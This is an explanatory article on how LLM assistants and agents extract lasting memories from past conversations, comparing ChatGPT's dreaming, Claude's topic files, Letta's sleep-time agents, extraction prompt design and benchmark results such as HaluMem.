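# Background extraction of memories from past conversations in LLM assistants and agents

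## Background extraction and the other ways an assistant can remember

Background extraction is a process, separate from replying to the user, that reads an AI assistant's past conversations and writes lasting memories from them. Later conversations start with those memories in place, without the user having to ask for them. The *extractor* consists of a large language model, the same kind of program that writes the assistant's replies, and its instructions. It reads a *transcript*, the stored full text of a conversation, and writes *memory entries*, each a single statement such as a fact, preference, event or lesson. Some products keep the entries as a list. Others combine them into a *profile*, a running summary of the user that the extractor revises as new conversations come in. The same process also serves agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other software.

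### Why a conversation starts blank

A language model learns from text during training and stores the result in its *weights*, the numbers that determine what it writes. Talking to the model afterwards does not change them. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for ordinary users, gives only one other source for an answer, the *context*, which is the text the model can read at that moment. A conversation from last month is in neither the weights nor the context unless somebody adds it.

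The same holds from one message to the next. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request to generate text as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, software sends the earlier messages again with every new one, and the model rereads the whole exchange. OpenAI can store the conversation and resend the earlier messages itself, but it still bills the developer for them each time.

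All of this has to fit in the *context window*, the maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model can read and write in a single request. The first release of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens, or about 140 short chat messages, according to *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023). Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of a million tokens (Anthropic, *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*), roughly three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a long chat nears the limit, the Claude app has the model summarize the conversation so far and continues from the summary.

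Summarizing can keep a conversation going, but it doesn't carry anything into the next one, which starts with only the text that the software inserts into the context window before the user's first message. In every product and experiment described here, memory is text that software places in that window. For example, *Sleep-time agents*, a documentation page from Letta, a company that grew out of the MemGPT project, describes a "memory block" as a labeled section of the context window with a character limit. A developer could in principle retrain the model's weights on each user's conversations instead, but LangChain, which makes software for building agents, calls it "fairly uncommon" for agents to change their own weights.

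### Four ways to carry a remark forward

Suppose a user asks for a dinner recipe in March and mentions, "I'm cooking for my sister, who is vegetarian." In April, the user opens a new conversation and asks for help with a family birthday dinner. Whether the assistant takes the sister's diet into account depends on how the product carries text from the first conversation into the second.

The simplest way is to put the full transcripts of past conversations into the new window. The model then has the remark word for word, along with the recipe it suggested and any complaint the user made about it. Nobody had to judge in March that the sister's diet would matter later. Packer and colleagues assume 50 tokens for an average message, and at that rate a million-token window holds nearly 20,000 messages. An assistant's answer today can run to several hundred words, so the real figure is much lower,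 but a month of light use might well fit. However, LangChain warns that most models still perform poorly over long contexts and get "distracted" by stale or off-topic content, while the replies become slower and more expensive. Every turn sends the whole window again, so the March conversations add to the cost of each new message in April.

An assistant can use less compute by leaving the transcripts in storage and searching them when needed. Many such searches rely on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes from pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Embedding search* computes a list for the query too and returns the stored texts whose lists are closest to it, so a query about meat-free dinners can find a remark about a vegetarian sister even though the two share no words.

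With search alone, the model starts the April conversation with no information about the sister. If the user asks, "What did I cook for my sister last month?", the model has an obvious reason to search and will probably find the March conversation. A request for a birthday menu gives it much less reason. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT does not search the history for every response, but looks for context when that is likely to improve the answer. The model can therefore miss a relevant conversation if nothing in the request suggests that one exists.

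The ranking of results matters too, because only the top few reach the window. An early and influential scheme comes from *Generative Agents* (2023), an experiment in which a language model ran 25 characters in a simulated town. The program scored each stored memory on three measures, rescaled each measure to run from 0 to 1, and added them up:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Relevance is the similarity between the embedding of the memory and the embedding of the query. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives when it stores the memory; cleaning a room got a 2 and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every hour since the program last retrieved the memory. A remark that has not been retrieved for thirty days keeps $0.995^{720}$, or less than 3%, of its original recency value before rescaling. A passing comment about dinner would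 presumably also rate low on importance, so the program would have to rely on relevance to retrieve the sister's diet in April.

When a search succeeds, it returns the original words, including details that a summary often leaves out. Packer and colleagues tested models with questions about five earlier chat sessions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% correctly with only a summary of the sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which let it search the full text. This is good evidence that summaries lose details people later ask about. It is weaker evidence for search itself, because the five sessions came to only about 60 messages, few enough to fit in GPT-4's context window, and the comparison did not include a model that read them all.

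An assistant can also take notes during a conversation. The model uses a tool to write a line to a store, and the software inserts the stored lines into later conversations. Such a note is called a *saved memory*. If the user had said, "Remember that my sister is vegetarian," the assistant would have had the fact in the next conversation. But the user made the March remark without asking the assistant to remember it. When ChatGPT's saved memories launched in April 2024, they depended on strong cues, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." An assistant built that way would most likely know nothing about the sister in April. A model allowed to save facts unprompted might record her diet, but it would have to notice the fact while working on the recipe. LangChain says that this multitasking can reduce the number and quality of the memories, and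 that the method also delays the reply.

Background extraction moves note-taking from the model that is answering to a separate extractor, which reads the conversation without also having to respond to the user. LangChain's *Long-term Memory in LLM Applications*, a guide to the LangMem software library, describes three steps: take in the conversation and the existing memories, ask a language model how to expand or consolidate them, and return the updated set. In an example from LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide*, the user writes, "I like dogs. My dog's name is Fido," and the library stores two entries, one stating that the user likes dogs as pets and the other that the user has a dog named Fido.

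The same process would turn the March remark into something like "User's sister is vegetarian", and perhaps "User cooks for their sister". In April those lines are in the context window before the user types anything, so the model can include a vegetarian main course in the birthday menu without a reminder from the user or any cue to search past conversations.

The drawback is that the April model works from the extractor's interpretation of the conversation and may never see the conversation itself. If the extractor wrongly wrote "User is vegetarian", the mistake would affect every later request for a recipe, because products aim to act on such entries. OpenAI uses "I'm vegetarian" as an example of a preference that ChatGPT should follow from then on. "User is cooking for their sister" would be accurate for only one evening. Even a correct entry leaves out the recipe and how it turned out.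 The extractor may also fail to record the remark at all. LangChain describes a trade-off between writing too much, which fills the store with clutter that interferes with later searches, and writing too little, which leaves gaps.

### Who decides, and when the writing happens

These methods differ in who decides what to keep and, separately, in when the writing happens. Sorting them on a single scale, from notes the user asked for to notes the system took unasked, conflates the two.

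| Way of remembering | Who decides what to keep | When the writing happens | What a new conversation opens with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading whole transcripts | Nobody; everything stays | No step beyond storing the chat | All the past text that fits |
| Searching transcripts on demand | Nobody in advance; the model selects when it searches | No step beyond storing the chat | Nothing until a search |
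| Saved memory | The user or the model | During the conversation | The saved notes |
| Background extraction | The extractor | Outside the reply, usually after the conversation | Memory entries or a profile |

Saved memory is the row most likely to mislead, because its name suggests that the user dictates every entry. OpenAI's definition also covers details that ChatGPT saves because they look useful. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) detected no user request behind 96% of the 2,050 ChatGPT memories they studied, so the model may have chosen most of what a store of saved memories contains. Explicit and passive memory are the ends of a range, and much of what real products do falls between them.

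Claude now saves memories at a different time, but the model still makes most of the choices about what to save. The older design rebuilt a summary of the user's chats every 24 hours, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. The current one adds to memory during the chat, and Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* stresses that the user need not say "remember this". Users can also correct or delete entries afterward in the settings. A user who knows when an assistant saved a detail, such as their sister's diet, still learns little about why it was saved.

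The distinction between extracting memories during a conversation and after it is also blurry. By default, Letta's background agent runs after every five steps of the main agent, which can easily be mid-conversation. This is still background extraction, because a separate process does the reading and writing and the reply does not wait for it.

Keeping the two questions separate makes it easier to interpret claims about which method works better. OpenAI reports that its background process recalls facts about users better than saved memories did. But the newer system relies less on explicit requests, writes outside the reply, and draws on many conversations together. Because these things changed at once, even a real improvement may be weak evidence that writing later caused it.

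### Origins

Researchers and developers worked out most of these ideas between 2023 and 2025. The characters in *Generative Agents* kept a log of everything they observed, and the program periodically drew conclusions from it, a step the paper calls *reflection*. Reflection started once the importance ratings of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per simulated day. The model read the latest 100 records, proposed three questions that they could answer, retrieved memories relevant to each question, and wrote insights that cited the supporting records by number, for instance that one character "is dedicated to his research on gentrification". The program added the insights to the log with pointers to their evidence, and later reflections could build on them. Packer and colleagues gave the job to the conversing model instead. Borrowing from operating systems,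 which move data between main memory and disk, they treated the context window as main memory and outside databases as the disk. When the window was, say, 70% full, the software warned the model to save what mattered. When it was full, the software replaced a batch of messages with a summary and kept the originals available for search. The model could also revise a short block of key facts about the user that always stayed in the window. In a 2024 post, LangChain gave the two arrangements the names that developers still use. A model that saves facts before it responds writes memory "in the hot path", and a separate process writes it "in the background". The LangMem guide later called these conscious and "subconscious" formation. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Letta moved memory editing from the conversing model to a second, background agent, on the grounds that a single agent doing everything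 could be slower and less reliable, and that memories it wrote piecemeal tended to become disorganized. LangChain, however, keeps the hot path as the default in *Memory*, its current guide for developers, and considers it sufficient for most applications.

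## Deciding when memories are written

The earliest option is LangChain's default, in which the model saves facts before it replies. A developer can also run an extractor right after each reply, every few turns, at the end of a session, once a day, or whenever the system is idle. Running it later gives the extractor more text to judge from, but leaves a longer period in which the user can start a new conversation without the memory being available.

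| When the writing happens | Delay to the reply | Cost | When a new conversation can use the memory | What the extractor can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the reply | Some | A tool call whenever the model saves something | At once | The conversation so far |
| Right after each reply | None | One run per turn | Within moments | The conversation so far, with the reply |
| Every few turns | None | One run per batch | After the next batch | Several exchanges together |
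| End of the session | None | One run per conversation | After the session closes | The whole conversation |
| Daily | None | One run per day | Up to a day later | All of the day's conversations |
| When idle | None | Whatever the developer will pay for | Depends on the gap between uses | Anything in storage |

Reading more text before writing a memory helps most when users change their minds. Suppose the user planning the birthday dinner writes that their sister is vegetarian, and six messages later adds that she has started eating fish. An extractor that runs after every reply stores the first version and then has to find and fix it. If the extractor waits until the conversation ends, it reads both remarks and can write one correct entry. A daily run can also find patterns across conversations, such as the user asking for help with three family dinners in a week.

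Running less often is cheaper too, mainly because an extractor usually rereads the existing memories each time so that it can update them. If the conversation has L tokens, the stored memories have M tokens, and the extractor runs R times, then it reads roughly

tokens read = L + R × M

If an extractor reads the new turns and 2,000 tokens of stored memories on each run, the total it reads depends on how often it runs. For a conversation of 50 turns and 10,000 tokens, it would read 110,000 tokens if it ran after every turn, 30,000 if it ran every five turns, and 12,000 if it ran once at the end. Moving from every turn to every five turns therefore saves 80,000 tokens, while waiting until the end saves only another 18,000.

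Delaying extraction does little harm within the same conversation, because the user's messages are normally still in the context window. The delay matters when the user starts another conversation, or hands the work to a different agent, before the extractor has run.

A customer-service call ends when someone hangs up, but a chat has no clear end because the user may add to it a week later. Salesforce's *Memory Extraction* documents how the business-software company's memory system for agents handles this with three triggers. The main one starts an extraction run when unprocessed messages fill about half of the model's context window. A timer starts runs for quiet conversations that would never reach that size, and a final run processes any remaining messages when the session closes. Each run reads the new messages along with earlier memories, summaries of past conversations and a few messages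 from the previous batch, and uses credits that the customer pays for.

How often the size trigger fires depends heavily on the model's context window. With a million-token window, a trigger set at half the window fires after 500,000 tokens, or 10,000 messages at the 50 tokens per message that Packer and colleagues assume. Few conversations get that long, so nearly all extraction with such a model would happen on the timer or in the closing run.

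### ChatGPT moved the writing into the background

From April 2024, ChatGPT wrote saved memories only during the conversation. OpenAI compares this to talking to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. In April 2025 the company added a background process called *dreaming*, which reads across many past chats and revises what ChatGPT remembers. The first version, Dreaming V0, ran alongside saved memories, and OpenAI now concedes that it was never good enough to work alone. Dreaming V3, which OpenAI began rolling out in June 2026, no longer depends on saved memories.

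OpenAI says it redesigned the system because memories went stale, some were incorrect, and the system had to work for hundreds of millions of users over several years. Memories went stale because a model that writes only during conversations has no occasion to revise "user is in Singapore" after the flight home, unless the trip comes up again. A background process can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" without any new message about the trip.

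The company evaluates memory against three aims:

- **Carrying context forward.** A user who once described their underwater camera asks what to buy for "my photography setup", and the recommendation has to fit that camera.
- **Following preferences.** A vegetarian who asks for meal ideas should get vegetarian ones.
- **Staying current.** The right answer depends on how much time has passed. A user who is back from Singapore and wants takeout tonight should not get restaurants in Singapore.

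OpenAI published the results as charts. All nine scores appear in 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

| Aim | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and Dreaming V0 | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying context forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

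Together, The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* and Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* give the same figures for every cell except the 9.4%, which comes only from 爱范儿.

On all three tests, adding the first background process raised scores more than replacing it with V3 did. The rise from 9.4% to 52.2% is good evidence that memories need revisiting after the conversation, since saved memories had no step for this. V3 still fails about one time-sensitive prompt in four. As OpenAI describes them, the tests use prompts where a memory should change the answer, so a system that brings up memories more readily could score higher even if it also brought them up where nobody wanted them.

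Dreaming reached free users later than paying ones because of its cost. A background process has to read conversations whether or not they contain anything worth keeping, so its cost grows with the amount users write. OpenAI offered dreaming to Plus and Pro subscribers for some time before it had a version for free users that it considered good enough and could afford to run. It says that unspecified "recent improvements" cut the compute needed to serve free users by a factor of about five and let it increase the memory capacity of paying users.

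A process that works from stored chats can also extract memories from old conversations. If someone turns memory on after months without it, ChatGPT may create memories from the chats still in their history, according to OpenAI's help page. A model that takes notes only during a conversation can't go back later for remarks it didn't record.

The main loss is predictability, because a saved memory stays as written until the user or the model changes it, while the background process can reword or drop what it took from past chats. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* recommends saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. One user in the forum thread *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* had relied on them as "a lightweight configuration layer", meaning a set of standing instructions, and found the change very disruptive. OpenAI has kept the old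 list as an option for some users, but Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, points out that switching back does not undo what dreaming has rewritten.

OpenAI does not seem to have redesigned the process since June. The *ChatGPT release notes* from late June to October 30, 2026 list memory changes for projects, temporary chats and locked chats, but no new version of dreaming. The help page says the improved memory "continually updates" its summary, but does not say how often. Some of the processing takes a while, since according to the release notes a new memory setting for a project may need a few hours to take effect.

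### Claude moved the writing into the chat

OpenAI never publicly committed to a fixed schedule, but Anthropic began with a daily one. Every new conversation outside a project started with the latest daily summary, or synthesis, of the user's chats. A fact from a morning chat might therefore not reach a conversation that afternoon. Users could avoid the wait by telling Claude directly what to remember, and the edit applied to the next conversation. This helped only with facts they thought to mention, a weakness that ChatGPT's saved memories shared.

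In August 2026, Anthropic switched from a daily synthesis to short files, each on one topic, that Claude writes during the chat. Anthropic gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. With the daily synthesis, a conversation opened an hour later could still have had the old date, but now the next conversation has the new one.

At the same time, Anthropic extended Claude's chat memory to Claude Cowork, a product in which Claude carries out longer tasks such as building a budget. This makes a day's lag more of a problem. Someone might discuss a conference in chat and ask Cowork to build the budget ten minutes later. If memory updated only overnight, Cowork would start without the headcount and the city. Anthropic doesn't give this as its reason for the new timing.

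The new design mainly gives up the review of conversations after they finish. A user may propose a September deadline and settle on October twenty messages later, and Claude has to notice that the topic file needs another edit. The daily synthesis drew on many finished conversations, so it could use the final decision from the start. Anthropic describes no later pass that compares the topic files with one another. If there is none, a mistake stays until Claude or the user happens to correct it.

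When a user deleted a conversation, its content dropped out of the daily synthesis within 24 hours, but a topic file remains after its source chat is deleted, and the user has to delete it separately. In both designs, Claude does not go back over conversations that took place while memory was paused. Since the daily synthesis could have done so, this looks more like a choice by Anthropic than a consequence of when memories are written.

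Anthropic's announcement includes no test scores, so it is hard to tell how these gains and losses balance out. The design itself makes memories fresher, but it is unclear whether Claude now stores more mistakes or misses more.

It is also unclear whether the new memory still counts as background extraction. Anthropic describes "Claude" as saving topics, which could mean either the answering model or a separate process running alongside it. If the answering model writes the memories, this is saved memory, with a model that saves much more freely than ChatGPT did in 2024.

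Anthropic has since moved users to the new version. Users who thought Claude had forgotten something could export their old memory until September 9, 2026, and paste the missing part into a chat. Anthropic's help page still describes the daily synthesis as available on Enterprise plans.

The two companies chose opposite approaches partly because they were fixing different problems. ChatGPT missed things that users never asked it to save and seldom updated what it had saved. Claude already collected facts without being asked, but its memory could be a day behind. A product can also combine the two approaches, as ChatGPT did between April 2025 and June 2026, by writing urgent facts during the chat and reorganizing them later. Anthropic still offers developers a background process, also called dreaming, that revises their agents' memories between sessions.

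### Letta's second agent

Letta's background agent, called a *sleep-time agent*, can also update memory in the middle of a conversation. By default, it receives the new messages after every five steps of the main agent. The main agent talks to the user and can search old messages, but only the sleep-time agent has tools for editing the main agent's memory blocks. The main agent reads whatever the blocks currently contain, even if the sleep-time agent is still revising them.

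Because nobody is waiting for the sleep-time agent, it can use a slower and more capable model. Letta's examples from 2025 use GPT-4o mini for the conversation and GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the memory. This is an advantage over writing memories during the reply, where the developer must either accept a slow conversation or use a faster, weaker model to write them.

Developers can change the interval. Letta recommends 5 or 10 steps because running the agent more often uses many tokens and brings diminishing returns. But with only a step counter, the last few messages of a conversation would stay unprocessed until the user came back. Salesforce's closing run handles those messages. Letta still labels its sleep-time agents experimental and warns that they may be unstable.

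### Thinking before the question arrives

Besides recording what the user said, a background process can work out conclusions that might be useful later. Letta and researchers at the University of California, Berkeley tested this in a 2025 paper also titled *Sleep-time Compute*. The tasks were mathematics and programming, not memories of past conversations, but the paper is still a useful early experiment on what a system gains by reasoning during idle time.

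Normally a model receives some context $c$ and a question $q$ together, and spends a budget $B$ of computation to reach an answer $a$:

$T_B(q, c) \rightarrow a$

With sleep-time compute, the model first reads the context alone and rewrites it into a new version, $c'$, that includes inferences it expects to need. When the question comes, the model answers from the new version with a much smaller budget $b$:

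$S(c) \rightarrow c'$, then $T_b(q, c') \rightarrow a$

The researchers made test questions by splitting existing math problems into a context and a question. One set, Stateful GSM-Symbolic, contains 7,500 grade-school word problems. The other, Stateful AIME, contains 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of a hard American high-school competition. In one of these, the context is a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack, Alice goes first, and whoever removes the last token wins. The question is how many stack sizes up to 2024 let Bob force a win. Before the question arrives, a model can work out from the rules that Bob wins when the number of tokens leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 after division by 5. It then only has to count the 809 such numbers up to 2024.

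With this preparation, models needed about five times fewer tokens after the question arrived to reach the same accuracy. Using more compute for the preparation raised accuracy further, by up to 13% on the word problems and 18% on the competition problems, though OpenAI's o1 improved only slightly. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini several independently prepared versions of a context, five generally worked better than ten. At the highest token budgets on the word problems, models without any preparation did slightly better. The researchers suspect that irrelevant material in the prepared text distracted the models.

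Fewer tokens after the question does not automatically mean fewer tokens overall, since the preparation uses tokens too. The paper estimates the total cost by counting each token that a user waits for as ten times as expensive as a token generated in idle time, because fast service costs more. If the preparation takes $s$ tokens and serves $n$ questions, the average cost per question is

$s/n + 10b$

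compared with $10B$ without preparation. The preparation pays for itself only if $s/n$ is less than $10(B - b)$. With ten questions about the same context, the average cost per question fell by up to 2.5 times. With few questions it was less favorable. The result also leans on the factor of ten, and a developer who pays the same price for both kinds of token would save less.

The same limits appeared in a test closer to real work. The researchers collected changes to open-source software that each touched at least three files, and let an agent study the code and some related changes in advance. They compared the files the agent edited with those the human programmers had edited, but did not check whether the agent's code worked. At low budgets, the prepared agent performed about as well as the unprepared one while using up to about a third fewer tokens. At high budgets, the unprepared agent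 did better, apparently because the prepared agent edited more files than necessary.

Preparation helps more when the question is easier to predict, because an inference made in advance saves work only if the question calls for it. The researchers used another language model, Llama 2 70B, to compute how probable each question was given the context. When they sorted the word problems into five groups by that probability, the advantage of preparation grew as the questions became more predictable. However, the predictable questions were also much simpler, and the comparison used only the lowest budget, which weakens the evidence.

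This suggests that a memory system should put different amounts of effort into storing a fact and reasoning ahead from it. The note "User's sister is vegetarian" takes a few tokens and can help with a dinner, a gift or a restaurant booking, whereas birthday menus drafted overnight help only if the user asks for one. A coding agent that works in the same project every day gets more predictable questions than a general assistant, so it probably has more to gain from thinking ahead.

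Inferences about a person may also be harder to check than inferences about a math problem. The sleep-time model in the experiment is instructed to draw all logical conclusions and "potential hypotheses", and to replace old facts with the most likely new ones when it is uncertain. In a math problem, a conclusion drawn from the rules is either right or wrong, and the model can check it. An extractor that followed the same instructions with a person's chats could turn three vegetarian recipes into "User is vegetarian", and it might have no way to check whether that is true.

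## Extracting facts and preferences from a conversation

A background extractor usually can't ask the user what a remark meant. It works from the transcript and its instructions, so avoiding a mistaken entry like "User is vegetarian" depends in large part on how developers write those instructions. Several companies and research groups have published their instructions, which differ on how much to keep and whether to trust the assistant's own messages but divide the work into similar steps.

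### From transcript to entries

The developer first has to choose how much text the extractor reads at once. A long stretch mixes several topics, while a short one may cut off the message that explains a pronoun. *DimMem* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cuts each conversation into overlapping windows. For chats with long replies, each window has 15 turns, including three repeated from the end of the previous window. The extractor may use the repeated turns to work out who "she" is or when "yesterday" was, but it must draw new entries only from the other twelve so that it doesn't store the same fact twice. A prompt from the memory company Zep, available in Glama's *extract edges*, applies the same idea to single messages. Earlier messages go in one block as background, and the model takes facts only from a separate block containing the current message.

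The software also has to label each message with its speaker. "Thai food would be perfect" is evidence of a preference if the user wrote it, but only a suggestion if the assistant did. Amazon's preference extractor reads only user and assistant messages, according to AWS's *User preference memory strategy*.

Memory systems differ in what they extract from the assistant's messages. One prompt from Mem0, a widely used memory library, says the model will be penalized for including anything from those messages, according to MemoryPlugin's *The Field Guide to AI Memory*. One of the extractors in *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) can use a fact from the assistant if the user "acknowledged or responded to" it. The system in *Selective Forgetting* (Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi, 2026) also stores the assistant's recommendations and factual claims, so that the user can ask about them later.

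A short fact extracted from an assistant's reply may not preserve enough of it to answer later questions. Rusu and colleagues tested their system on LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. It correctly answered 60.7% of the 56 questions about something the assistant had said, while a system that searched the original messages answered 91.1%. The extractor was a small model, GPT-4o mini, and the two systems searched in different ways, so extraction may not explain the whole difference.

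Qiu and colleagues extract memories mainly from the user's messages, but give each memory a pointer to its source. When a question concerns one of the assistant's earlier replies, the software follows the pointers and adds the original wording to the context. On LongMemEval, it did this for 12.2% of questions, and accuracy on questions about the assistant's replies rose by 48.2 points.

Much of an extractor's prompt specifies what to keep. Qiu and colleagues ask for three types of entry: facts, such as a job or a relationship; episodes, such as a trip or a plan; and profile entries, such as a lasting preference or habit. They tell the model to skip greetings, thanks, small talk and formatting requests that matter only for the current task, and not to turn a single event into a long-term trait. Kang and colleagues ask for more, putting completeness ahead of brevity and including emotional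 responses and plans "even if they seem minor". A sample prompt in Mem0's *Introduction to Custom Fact Extraction Prompt* is much narrower because it is for a shop's customer support, and it covers only user information, order details and the customer's problem.

An entry also has to make sense without the conversation around it, so the extractor replaces pronouns with names or roles, and relative dates with absolute ones. Under the rules in *DimMem*, "yesterday" in a message from May 8, 2023 becomes May 7, 2023. The extractor has to calculate dates from the time of the message, not the time it runs. Otherwise, a process that runs overnight could date an event a day late, and one that processes a year-old chat could be wrong by a year. If a date is uncertain, Kang and colleagues have the extractor write something like "around June 2025" or "exact date unclear".

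The output is usually a JSON list with one fact per entry. "User's sister is vegetarian and loves chickpeas" should become two entries, so that changing one doesn't affect the other. An entry in *DimMem* has a sentence of text, a type, and fields for time, location, reason, purpose and keywords. The extractor leaves a field empty when the conversation doesn't support a value. A pointer to the original turn shows where the entry came from, so someone can check the claim later. Mem0 now returns a field named "attributed_to" with its memories for a similar purpose.

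In one test, recording where each entry came from mattered more than the descriptive fields. When Qiu and colleagues reduced their entries to plain text, accuracy on LongMemEval fell from 78.2% to 69.6%, a net loss of 43 correct answers. Of these, 31 were to questions about the assistant's earlier replies, probably because the software could no longer look the replies up.

Finally, the prompt must allow the extractor to return an empty list. In Mem0's sample prompt, both "Hi." and "The weather is nice today." produce no facts. Mem0 recommends including such examples so that the model learns to skip similar messages. Setting a target number of entries discourages empty lists. MemoryPlugin describes a Mem0 checklist under which a conversation of ten or more messages should typically yield five to fifteen memories. This target may help the model find facts late in a conversation, but a long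 exchange about a spreadsheet formula may contain none.

### Six messages about dinner

An invented conversation shows how these rules work together. On Saturday, March 14, 2026, a user asks what to make for dinner that night and adds, "I'm cooking for my sister, who is vegetarian." The assistant suggests a mushroom risotto that takes 45 minutes. In the third message, the user asks for something quicker: "I'm worn out and can't face cooking today. I moved to Leeds last week, and the new kitchen only has two burners." The assistant suggests a chickpea curry that takes 25 minutes and says, "Since you like spicy food, I've added an extra chili." The user replies, "That works. She loves chickpeas." In the sixth message, the assistant gives a shopping list.

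A good extractor might write five entries:

| Entry | Type | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's sister is vegetarian. | Fact | Empty | User, message 1 |
| The user moved to Leeds in the week of March 2, 2026. | Episode | March 2–8, 2026 | User, message 3 |
| The user's kitchen in Leeds has only two burners. | Fact | As of March 14, 2026 | User, message 3 |
| The user planned to cook a chickpea curry for their sister on March 14, 2026. | Episode | March 14, 2026 | User, messages 1 and 5; assistant, message 4 |
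| The user's sister loves chickpeas. | Profile | Empty | User, messages 1 and 5 |

The entries about the curry and the chickpeas each need more than one message. "She loves chickpeas" makes sense only with the first message, which mentions the sister. The user never wrote "curry", so the extractor has to connect "That works" to the assistant's suggestion. An extractor that read only the user's messages could not tell which recipe they had chosen. If an extractor ran on the shopping list alone, it should return an empty list.

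If the extractor instead writes "User is vegetarian", it has attributed a correct fact to the wrong person. Qiu and colleagues make this mistake less likely by requiring each entry to state whom it is about. A pointer to the first message also makes the mistake easy to spot.

If a user says they are too tired to cook one evening, storing "User dislikes cooking" would wrongly record a lasting preference. Under the broad rules of Kang and colleagues, the extractor could reasonably store "The user felt worn out on March 14, 2026", because a dated statement stays accurate however the user feels later. Under narrower rules, it would store nothing about the mood.

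Stopping the extractor from writing "User likes spicy food" is harder. The assistant guessed this, and the user never confirmed it. But the user replied "That works" to the message containing the guess, and a model could read this as accepting both the guess and the recipe. A rule that allows facts the user "responded to" is therefore too loose unless the extractor checks which part of the message the reply addressed.

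An extractor might also write everything about the sister and the curry but miss the move to Leeds. MemoryPlugin uses the term "first-topic dominance" for cases where the model covers the first subject of a message thoroughly and treats the rest as filler. Unlike a false entry, an omission leaves nothing in the store for the user to notice and correct. The move is probably the most useful fact in the conversation, since it affects the answers to later questions about restaurants, weather, doctors and trains.

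### How often extractors get it right

Testing only with questions at the end can't show which of these mistakes caused a wrong answer. If an assistant can't say where the user lives, the extractor may have missed the move, a later step may have overwritten the new location, or the search may have failed to find it. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, first released November 2025, revised January 2026) scores extraction, updating and answering separately.

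The researchers simulated 20 users. They started from short descriptions of people, had GPT-4o check and refine a profile for each, then generated a life story covering 10 to 20 years. Jobs, health and relationships changed along with the user's career, while tastes changed separately. One user favors Labradors until visiting a friend who has a Golden Retriever. The researchers wrote a list of reference memories from each event, then generated a conversation that contained them. They ended up with 14,948 reference memories and 3,467 questions. The medium set has about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The long set keeps the same reference memories and questions but adds encyclopedia questions and math problems to reach about a million tokens per user.

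The conversations also contain 2,648 false memories, in which the assistant mentions something untrue about the user and the user neither confirms nor denies it. Eight people checked 700 sessions from the medium set and judged 95.7% of the memories and questions correct.

After each session, GPT-4o compares the system's entries with the reference list and the conversation. The main measures of extraction are:

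- **Recall** is the number of reference memories that the system extracted correctly, divided by the number it should have extracted.
- **Accuracy** is the average score of all the entries the system wrote. An entry gets full credit if the conversation or reference list supports everything in it, half if they support part of it, and none otherwise.
- **Target memory precision** is the same average, but only for entries on subjects that the reference list covers.
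- **False-memory resistance** is the share of the planted false memories that the system did not store. Higher is better.

Suppose an extractor gets three of the five dinner entries right and adds "User likes spicy food". Its recall is 3/5, or 60%. Its accuracy is 3/4, or 75%, if the judge rejects the added entry, but a lenient judge might accept it because the assistant's remark is in the conversation. False-memory resistance directly measures whether the extractor avoids adding false entries like this one, and here it is 0%.

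F1 combines recall with target memory precision:

F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

On the medium set, Mem0 had a recall of 42.91% and a target memory precision of 86.26%, which give an F1 of 57.3%.

The table shows the results for six memory systems that developers can add to an assistant. Each cell gives the result for the medium set first, then the long set.

| System | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | False-memory resistance (%) | F1 (%) | Correct updates (%) | Correct answers (%) |
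|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 → 3.2 | 60.9 → 46.0 | 56.8 → 87.7 | 57.3 → 6.2 | 25.5 → 1.5 | 53.0 → 28.1 |
| Mem0 with a graph | 43.3 → 2.2 | 61.9 → 41.3 | 55.7 → 88.4 | 57.9 → 4.4 | 24.5 → 1.5 | 54.7 → 32.4 |
| Memobase | 14.6 → 6.2 | 32.3 → 25.6 | 80.8 → 85.4 | 25.1 → 11.6 | 5.2 → 4.1 | 35.3 → 33.6 |
| MemOS | 74.1 → 81.9 | 59.6 → 43.8 | 44.9 → 28.9 | 79.7 → 82.1 | 62.1 → 65.3 | 67.2 → 64.4 |
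| Supermemory | 41.5 → 53.0 | 60.8 → 29.7 | 51.8 → 36.9 | 56.9 → 65.5 | 16.4 → 17.0 | 54.1 → 53.8 |
| Zep | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | 47.3 → 37.4 | 55.5 → 50.2 |

MemOS found far more of the reference memories than the other systems, but also stored more than half of the false ones. It wrote 71,793 entries on the medium set, nearly five for every reference memory, while Mem0 wrote 16,291. The two had almost the same accuracy, but because MemOS wrote so many more entries, the credit it lost is equivalent to about 29,000 entirely wrong entries, compared with 6,400 for Mem0.

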